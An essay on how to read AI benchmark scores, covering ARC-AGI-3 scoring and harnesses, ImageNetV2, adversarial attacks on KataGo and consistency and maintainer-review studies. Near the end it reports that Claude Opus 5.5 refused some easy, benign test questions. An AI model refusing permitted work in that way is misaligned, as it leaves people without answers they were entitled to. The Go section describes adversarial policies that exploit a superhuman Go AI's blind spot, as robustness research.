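To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. The designers call the effect on scores negligible, because a model that finished at exactly that point would get only 4% for the level. This is true of the level itself, but models have to complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on level 2 in the example would also miss levels 3 to 6, which carry 18 of the 21 points. A model that starts slowly but would have played the later levels well could therefore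 lose a lot of points.

### How people set the baseline

The human baseline comes from members of the public who played each game for the first time at a testing centre in San Francisco. At launch in March 2026, the baseline for a level was the number of moves made by the second-best player. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that on 14 April ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15.

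ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest route, so the second-best player's move count partly reflected luck. And under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% for the game. ARC Prize says the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. On the same day, it also replaced 15 of the public games with new versions, and the human move counts for those games changed too. Scores on the public games from before and after that date are therefore not strictly comparable.

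On the hardest levels, the new baseline may be the same as the old one. ARC Prize takes the median only among people who completed the level, and if there are two middle players, it uses the slower one. When two or three people complete a level, the baseline is therefore the second-best player, as it was under the old rule. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the final level.

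Leaving out people who failed also makes the baseline higher than typical human performance. ARC Prize published results from 342 human attempts at the public games, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). The public games are meant to be easier than the hidden ones. An AI that fails a level gets zero for it, so a person scored by the same rules would usually fall well short of 100%.

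A forum user made a harsher criticism in *momom2's shortform*, arguing that ARC Prize had designed the metric to give people high scores, punish anything worse and hide anything better. The user concluded that the result is close to a yes-or-no verdict on whether an AI plays as well as the best humans. That conclusion turned out to be wrong, because models have since scored at many points between 0% and 100%. But the complaint about hiding better play is fair, because a model that needs half as many moves as the baseline on every level scores 100%, the same as a model that only matches it.

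### From 24% to 91%

In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the ARC-AGI-2 contest. The target was 85%, and the best score on the private tasks was NVARC's 24.03%.

On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced the results of the next contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Across the two contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the first eligible entry to reach 85% was to receive a $200,000 bonus, but Faisal says the four teams shared $150,000. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

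Chen's score is close to what the best commercial models achieve without such limits. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. With each score based on 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so the 4.6-point gap between them could be due to chance. The two scores also come from different hidden tasks. Around the end of 2025, the best commercial systems were about 30 points ahead of the contest winner.

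The 2026 entries ran on the same four GPUs for the same twelve hours, so better hardware during the test can't explain the improvement. Entrants must have used that time better or started with more capable models.

### Inside one of the top entries

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. These are scores from the public leaderboards, which for ARC-AGI-2 use the semi-private tasks. The system is built on a downloadable model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder says has 176 billion parameters. (Nguyen and Trinh, who used the same model, say 125 billion.)

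Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, so 176 billion parameters would take up 352 gigabytes, and the contest computer has only 96. The model consists largely of small networks called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the others at three bits per parameter. At that precision, even the full 176 billion parameters would need only 66 gigabytes. Frieder then limited the loss in performance by training the compressed model to imitate the original.

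On ARC-AGI-2, the system works on a puzzle as follows:

1. Several agents, each in a separate workspace, write programs that might express the rule.
2. Each agent tests its programs and corrects them.
3. A further step, the refiner, looks over the agents' solutions and revises the proposed answer grids.

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent makes a guess about the rules and tests it with a short series of moves. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts it might use again. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent uses these files to keep what it learned early in a long game.

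Much of the remaining work went into speed. For instance, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model produce each one. For one submission to each contest, Frieder also trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the scores.

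The table compares this system with others that ran within the ARC-AGI-2 limits. Scores are for the semi-private tasks unless marked.

| Entry | Main component | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 winner | Model with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on synthetic puzzles | 24.0 (private) |
| Case and Danger | AlexNot combined with NVARC's model | 31.5 |
| Nguyen and Trinh | NVARC's model with further training | 33.1 (average of five runs) |
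| Nguyen and Trinh | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.0 |
| Nguyen and Trinh | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.7 |
| Frieder | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 87.2 |
| Chen, 2026 winner | | 91.3 (private) |

Nguyen and Trinh's three rows suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, though they ran each model differently. When Tufa Labs won a mid-contest prize in June 2026 for its work on the ARC-AGI-3 games, it similarly attributed its progress to better downloadable models and the ability to see images, according to ARC Prize. Tools the team had built by hand made the results worse.

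But a good model isn't enough. Frieder scored 30 points more than Nguyen and Trinh using the same hardware and downloaded model on the same hidden tasks. Most of that difference must come from the entrants' own software, compression and training.

### What happens before the clock starts

The contest limits apply only while an entry is running. They don't cover the computation Qwen's developers used to train the model, which entrants can simply download, or the entrants' own preparation. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the hidden tasks. If each took the full twelve hours, they would total about 9,000 GPU-hours, compared with 48 for the run that produces a final score.

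Repeated runs also let entrants keep whatever happens to work on the semi-private tasks. The organisers guard against this by ranking the final entries on the private tasks. Entrants must also publish their code before they learn their private scores, so anyone can check it for knowledge that people built in by hand. Inspecting the code is less useful for the downloaded model, because companies that release a model seldom release its training data.

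A few researchers avoid most of these hidden costs by training very small models from scratch. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 paper prize, has about seven million parameters. It solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has no earlier training and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The model trained on about a thousand puzzles, including the examples, but not the answers, from the puzzles it would have to solve. It scored 44% on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Training and answering the ARC-AGI-1 tasks together cost 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent per task.

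These scores are far below Chen's, but they are much better evidence about how efficiently a system learns. Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, which are small and mostly known for Vakde's model but enormous and unknown for an entry built on Qwen. A contest could rank entries by something closer to the formula if it limited training data as well as hardware. The organisers would then have to check each model's training data, which is practical only for models that entrants train themselves.

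Small models have also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, higher than NVARC's winning score a year earlier. The model may still have learned from a lot of data, because developers can train a small model on millions of synthetic puzzles, and "from scratch" excludes only earlier training on something else.

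### Astra used fewer moves than people

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, its designers expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI. They thought that even an AI that could complete a game might need to explore much more than a person would.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels in the more favourable of two test set-ups, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average, ARC Prize reports. ARC Prize now says that brute-force methods still waste moves, but that leading models show an almost all-or-nothing pattern, usually playing about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

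This is strong evidence that Astra wasn't succeeding by blind trial and error, which the metric was designed to detect. The evidence is more convincing because the designers had predicted a different result. But it doesn't show that Astra learns twice as efficiently as people, for three reasons.

The move count includes both the moves spent exploring a game and those spent carrying out a plan. Suppose a person spends 20 moves learning what the keys do and 40 reaching the goal by a roundabout route. A model that also spends 20 moves learning the keys, but then reaches the goal in 10, has halved the total without learning any faster. The designers have also estimated the fewest moves a player needs after learning a game. Subtracting that estimate from each player's total would not completely separate exploring from carrying out a plan, but comparing the players' routes with the shortest one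 would show how much of Astra's advantage came from planning.

People also had little reason to save moves. They received $5 for each game they completed and nothing extra for doing it efficiently, and they had 90 minutes to play as many games as they could. For someone in a hurry, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. Astra could think at length before each move without lowering its score.

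Finally, the move count excludes any training done before the game. OpenAI might have trained Astra on thousands of similar games or on none, and readers could not tell which from the number of moves. The designers try to limit the value of such training by making the hidden games unlike the public ones.

The second problem would be the easiest to fix. ARC Prize could pay a new group of people for using fewer moves, with no time limit, and see how much of Astra's lead remains.

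## Separating the model from the software around it

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than people in the more favourable of ARC Prize's two test set-ups. Both set-ups ran the same model on the same hidden games but with different harnesses (the software around the model), and Astra's best score was 37 points higher with one than with the other. Readers therefore need to know what the harness did before they credit a score to the model.

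### What a harness does

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Each time the model has to act, the harness sends it text or images, and the model replies. If the model seems to remember an earlier move, the harness has sent it a record of that move. This hardly matters for a short question, but an ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves, so the harness's designer has to make several choices.

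The software around a model determines how a game is presented to it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a game in different forms. With the grid as rows of numbers, the model made 200 to 300 moves without reaching the goal. With a picture, it reached the goal in 12 to 24 moves. With a picture, a description of the objects and the ability to run Python, it needed six moves, compared with about ten for people. This was a single trial on a single level, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

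Current models usually write private reasoning before they reply. Another choice is whether the harness returns this reasoning with the next request or discards it and keeps only the move and a short note.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the history no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness can drop the oldest messages, which is called rolling truncation, or replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction.

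Finally, some harnesses let the model run code and save files. The model can then write a simulation of the game and search for a solution without making any moves. Some harnesses go much further. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills, hand work to other agents and rewrite its own instructions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and two settings

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games, and uses 160 replays to examine where they went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI because Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so its researchers examined some of Sol's attempts.

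OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's confusion to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full-sized grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 43 grids. In a game of a few hundred moves, the harness would have dropped most of what Sol had seen.

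OpenAI ran the 25 public games again with the reasoning kept and compaction turned on, as in its own products. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

With only 25 games, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two settings. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that the official score understates its model's ability. But neither setting gave Sol any information about the games, and the gain came from letting it use more of what it had already seen and worked out.

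### GPT-6 Astra and the Provider Adapter

ARC Prize now tests some models with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, using features built by the model's developer. The table gives ARC Prize's results for Astra on the semi-private games in September 2026.

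| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The amount of reasoning changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to reconstruct the game every time, and more reasoning presumably helps it do that.

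The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning is only part of the explanation. With reasoning turned off, Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 61 points. Most of that gain probably came from how the harness handled the rest of the history.

Astra scored lower under the Standard harness with reasoning set to low effort than with reasoning turned off. One untested explanation is that a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible reply, which may become part of the notes, while a model set to low effort does so in hidden reasoning that is then lost.

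The Standard harness therefore also tests how well a model takes notes. Astra was good at this. It invented a compact shorthand for the games. One of its notes recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

### One column, two harnesses

Faisal gives scores for newer models under both harnesses, taken from ARC Prize's December 2026 results. The table adds GPT-6 Astra's best scores.

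| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz put Fable 5.2's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 at 79% in November 2026. ARC Prize's list of results gives 97.7%, but the list has only one score per model and does not name the harness. The 97.7% is probably a Provider Adapter score, because the list's scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their Provider Adapter results.

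Older entries in the same column, such as GPT-5.6's 7.78%, come from the official harness that OpenAI criticised. A reader of the column would conclude that OpenAI's models went from 8% to almost 100% between July and September. Standard scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The choice of harness also affects which model comes first. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by two with the Provider Adapter. Either lead could be due to chance. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two Standard scores could be as large as eight points with 55 games.

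The Provider Adapter scores are now too close together to rank these models, while the Standard scores still span 31 points. In that sense, the benchmark is saturated only under the Provider Adapter harness. However, part of the spread in Standard scores may reflect skill at taking notes, which is useful but isn't quite what the games were designed to measure.

### Claude Opus 5 inside other agents

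Other developers have built their own harnesses. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on the semi-private games at high reasoning effort. It completed every level of the 25 public games when run inside agents from NVIDIA and Strands Agents.

NVIDIA first used its agent, AVO, to speed up low-level programs for graphics chips, running it continuously for seven days. AVO stores what it has tried and learned in a memory that persists across context windows. A supervisor component checks for signs that the agent is stuck and can steer it towards a different approach. With Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in 6,624 moves. VISTA, an earlier harness, needed 7,542 with the same model.

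The agent in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* keeps its memory in ordinary files:

1. The software records each new grid in a log.
2. When it has no more moves to play, it starts a fresh agent, which searches the log and can write and run short programs.
3. The agent saves a list of its next moves in another file.
4. The software plays those moves, records the results and starts again.

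Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Strands Agents adapted this design from PRO-LONG, a research harness that ARC Prize also tried with Astra. In a maze game with guards, Astra used PRO-LONG to write a program for finding routes, then added others for handling combat and moving patrols and for checking its predictions against what happened.

The 30% score comes from the semi-private games and the 99.95% from the public ones, which are easier. Strands Agents nevertheless presents the difference as intelligence that goes unused without a harness. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That gap is too small to explain a gain of 70 points, so the agents must have helped a great deal, but nobody can say exactly how much. NVIDIA makes the same point about its own result and adds that its reasoning setting also differed from ARC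 Prize's.

Sol's results allow a somewhat cleaner comparison because the model and the public games stayed the same. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35% with Schema, a harness in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, tests it on past moves and uses it to plan.

The last figure is slightly inflated. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that when a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort level and kept the better score. If a model were equally likely to score 40 or 100 on a game, whatever the effort level, its true average would be 70. This procedure would raise the reported average to 85.

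### Equal terms or normal use

ARC Prize says its Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface. It says its other harness, the Provider Adapter, shows how well a model does with the tools its developer built for managing long tasks.

The best argument for the Standard harness is that it gives researchers a common basis for comparison. If every company supplied its own software, a higher score could come from a better model or from better engineering. Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves from one move to the next, so they can't check what it contains. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help.

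A common interface may still suit some models better than others. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. A harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning also hurts a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than one trained to keep good notes.

The case for the Provider Adapter is that it tests the model as people use it. OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. If that feature will always be on, a company choosing a model for long tasks has little reason to care how well the model works without it.

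The Provider Adapter arguably also allows a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, so PRO-LONG's results are not directly comparable with theirs. But the testers could all remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which a model can't do if the harness discards its reasoning.

### What a low score shows

A low score under a poor harness can therefore understate a model's ability, much as a baby's clumsiness hid what it knew about falling objects. Until someone has tested the model with the kind of memory it was trained to use, a low score is weak evidence of inability. A high score with a minimal harness is strong evidence of ability, because the model had little help.

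A model's highest score with any harness isn't necessarily its true ability. Some harnesses only give back what the model has produced, such as its reasoning, notes and programs, but others supply knowledge. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids*, for instance, has a component that finds symmetries and enclosed areas and compares each object with eight common roles in games. Part of the agent's score is therefore due to the person who wrote that component.

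A harness also can't make up for everything a model lacks. That agent began as an adaptation of an open harness that had scored 95.5% on the public games with Opus 5. The adapted version scored at most 0.27% on the hidden games with a downloadable model. It restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without reaching a goal. The games and the time limit also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution, but the harness plainly wasn't enough on its own.

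### Harnesses tuned on public games

Developers can see the public games while they build a harness, so they may unintentionally fit it to those games. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness designed around a small set of public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

A harness's developers may disagree with others about whether it is general. In the forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv passed on a claim that a harness built by the company Symbolica was not specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific to ARC-AGI-3 and pointed to the instructions it gave the model.

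*Transforming Integer Grids* reports that its improved agent averaged 63.5% on the public games and 16.53% on the hidden ones, using the same model and the same kind of computer. The gap probably overstates the effect of tuning, because the hidden games are harder, there are more of them to play in the same nine hours, and the public figure doesn't give later levels extra weight.

Gains from a harness can also carry over to hidden games. Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter came from games that OpenAI had not seen. Frieder's contest agent, which keeps notes in files, scored 75.56% on hidden games. Both harnesses rely mainly on general ways of remembering and testing ideas, so there is less reason to expect them to fail on a new game.

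AVO and the Strands agent are also fairly general, and AVO's earlier work on chip programs is some evidence of that. But NVIDIA took parts of its game interface from VISTA, and Strands Agents took its tools from PRO-LONG, so both benefited from earlier work on ARC-AGI-3. Their scores show what Opus 5 can do on the public games with good software. They are much less precise evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar games, and a run on the semi-private set would resolve most of that uncertainty.

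### How to report a score

A developer can make a result much easier to interpret as follows:

1. Name the harness, and say what the model saw each turn, what it could keep and whether it could run code.
2. Name the set of tasks, since a public score and a semi-private score are not comparable.
3. Give the effort level, the total cost and the number of runs, including any that were repeated because of a low score.
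4. Change one thing at a time. To measure AVO's contribution, NVIDIA could run Opus 5 on the public games with the Standard harness and with AVO, at the same effort level. It could then remove the memory and the supervisor in turn.
5. Stop changing the harness, then run it once on hidden tasks.

Even a careful comparison measures a harness's effect only under the conditions tested. The Provider Adapter added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. A developer who tested only one of these settings would see that the adapter helps but could badly misjudge how much it helps at the other, so the comparison is worth repeating at two or more effort levels.

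## Testing the same skill outside the benchmark

Asking Cleo to write out her answers exposes her shortcut. Similarly, the last check on an AI system's high score is to test the same skill in a different way. Researchers have made small changes, such as collecting new photographs for an old image test, and much larger ones, such as asking programmers whether they would accept a model's code.

### A fresh copy of ImageNet

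In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new version of the ImageNet test, trying to change only the photographs. They repeated the steps that had produced ImageNet. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. The new test, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs that no developer had tuned a model to.

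If a model does worse on the new test, the drop has three parts:

A_old − A_new = (A_old − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − A_new)

A_old and A_new are the model's accuracy on the old and new tests. A is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of photographs gathered the original way, and A′ is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply gathered the new way.

- A_old − A is what developers gained by adjusting their models to the old photographs.
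- A − A′ is any difference in difficulty between the two ways of gathering photographs.
- A′ − A_new is chance, which is about one percentage point at most with 10,000 photographs.

Every model dropped by far more than chance would explain. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line fits the scores well:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

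The slope is above 1, so better models' scores dropped slightly less. This is evidence against tuning as the explanation. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the new photographs being harder. When they kept only the easiest of the new photographs, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

The models' ranking hardly changed, but their scores differed by about 11 points between two tests that separate teams built using the same procedure. Under the looser rule that allows five guesses, the best model's score fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. A model's lead of a point or two over people on such a test is therefore weak evidence of greater ability.

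Coding tests show a similar pattern. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reworked tasks from SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, without changing what the code does. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, the agent solved fewer of the reworked tasks than of the originals. Scores in the other three rose by no more than chance would explain. The models' ranking changed in only one of four comparisons, where two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places.

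### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

An opponent looks for the cases a system handles worst, whereas Recht and colleagues did not set out to find photographs that models get wrong. The board game Go shows how different the results can be. Players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The strongest public program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself and examines many possible positions before each move.

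Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass at the wrong moment, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained the attacker again, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training had.

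The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before KataGo loses the ring.

KataGo is much stronger than any human in ordinary play when it examines 4,096 positions per move, but the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million. Examining ten million positions takes KataGo over an hour per move, even on a fast home computer.

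The attacker loses to amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go. The trick is also simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

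KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of this defence and tried two others. They had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds, and they built a Go program on a different type of neural network.

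| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on both kinds of position, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small centre | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

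The defences helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. However, each defended program learned to handle the attacks in its training but still lost to slightly different ones.

A person who lost as KataGo did would change their play after a game or two, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain the defence to a novice. KataGo practised on many ring positions and still failed on rings of a new shape. It evidently lacks the general grasp that amateurs have of when a ring of stones is safe. The comparison supports this conclusion even though no human player has to face an opponent who has practised against a frozen copy of them.

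KataGo is still strong enough to beat professionals in normal games, but the attacks show that results in those games are poor evidence about its worst-case play. This weakness matters very little to someone who uses KataGo to study their own games. A similar weakness would matter much more in a system that other people profit from fooling, such as a fraud detector. A long record without failures isn't much reassurance either, since Go players had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues published the attack.

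### Harder successors

Designers of new benchmarks also look for what models can't do, but they change the task itself. Paul predicts that models will rank in the same order if a new version of a test keeps the structure of the questions, and that their scores will collapse if the structure changes.

Paul tested the first prediction with 264,761 reworded questions. Within each group of models, the rankings before and after rewording had a Kendall correlation above 0.9. This is the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, so 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs kept their order. However, of two models that both scored 100%, one was about 40 times as sensitive to rewording as the other.

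Rankings are reliable only if whatever distorts the scores affects every model in about the same way. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* makes this point and shows with artificial data that confusing the two uses of a test can reverse a ranking. For instance, if one developer trained on the test questions and another did not, both the scores and the order may be wrong.

Paul cites two cases for the second prediction. The score fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. It also fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks, though the models ranked in the same order on both.

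The drop in scores from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates the change in what models could do, because ARC-AGI-2 counts solved puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 also penalises extra moves. The official harness probably lowered the models' scores further.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score with one harness. Paul's criticism of the inference still holds, because anyone who took 84.6% on the puzzles as a sign that the models available in March could learn an unfamiliar game would have been wrong.

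Astra's success does undermine the stronger conclusion that high scores on the puzzles were a dead end. A collapse in scores on a new test shows what particular models could not do with particular software at the time. It is poor evidence of a lasting barrier, and this one appeared to last about six months. Scores may have risen so quickly because the puzzles and the games draw on a common ability that was already improving, or because developers started training models on games once they knew games were the target. Either explanation would produce a rapid rise, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

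The drop in score from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro is also hard to interpret. Faulty tests limit a model to roughly 84% on SWE-bench Verified unless it has seen the solutions, so a score of 93.9% probably reflects some leaked solutions. These might account for as many as ten of the 16 points lost on SWE-bench Pro. Overly strict tests may also have reduced the SWE-bench Pro score, since OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check one specific change to a project.

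### Getting easy questions right every time

A model can also show a skill inconsistently on questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 such questions for Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, grouped into 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

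Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how likely it was that four answers drawn at random from those six would all be right. If c of the six are right, that probability is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For five right answers out of six, it is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the family's score, the probability of getting 16 answers right out of 16.

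This standard is strict. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and misses the fourth once, it has answered 23 of 24 correctly (96%), but its score for the family is only a third.

| Model | Right on a single try (%) | All 16 answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
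| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The top five models average 85.8% in the last column. If their mistakes were random, their single-try scores would predict a much lower average, since a model that is right 97% of the time on a single try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. Their mistakes must therefore cluster on particular questions. Some failures are refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score in the last column by 4.4 points.

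Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve at least one question in nearly every family. This standard is generous, since one right answer out of 16 is enough to meet it. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which looks more like a gap in ability than a slip. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models answered that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and gave 11 wrong answers to the family's other three questions combined.

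Misreading an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent it. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only three points on vision.

The study doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because the researchers didn't ask people the same questions repeatedly. Four people tried one question from each family, using at most pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and were right 90.8% of the time. That is lower than the single-try scores of the models in the table, even though the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. If people's mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's mistakes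 cluster too.

The choice of questions also counts against the models, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of a group of earlier models got it wrong. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails at everyday tasks. They are better evidence that models scoring around 97% on a single try can have quite different levels of consistency. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are one point apart on a single try but nine points apart when they have to be right every time.

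### Would maintainers accept the code?

People usually want a skill for some purpose other than a test. In a real project, a fix that passes SWE-bench's automated tests would also need approval from a maintainer, one of the programmers responsible for the code.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes by AI systems, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

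The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the models' automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

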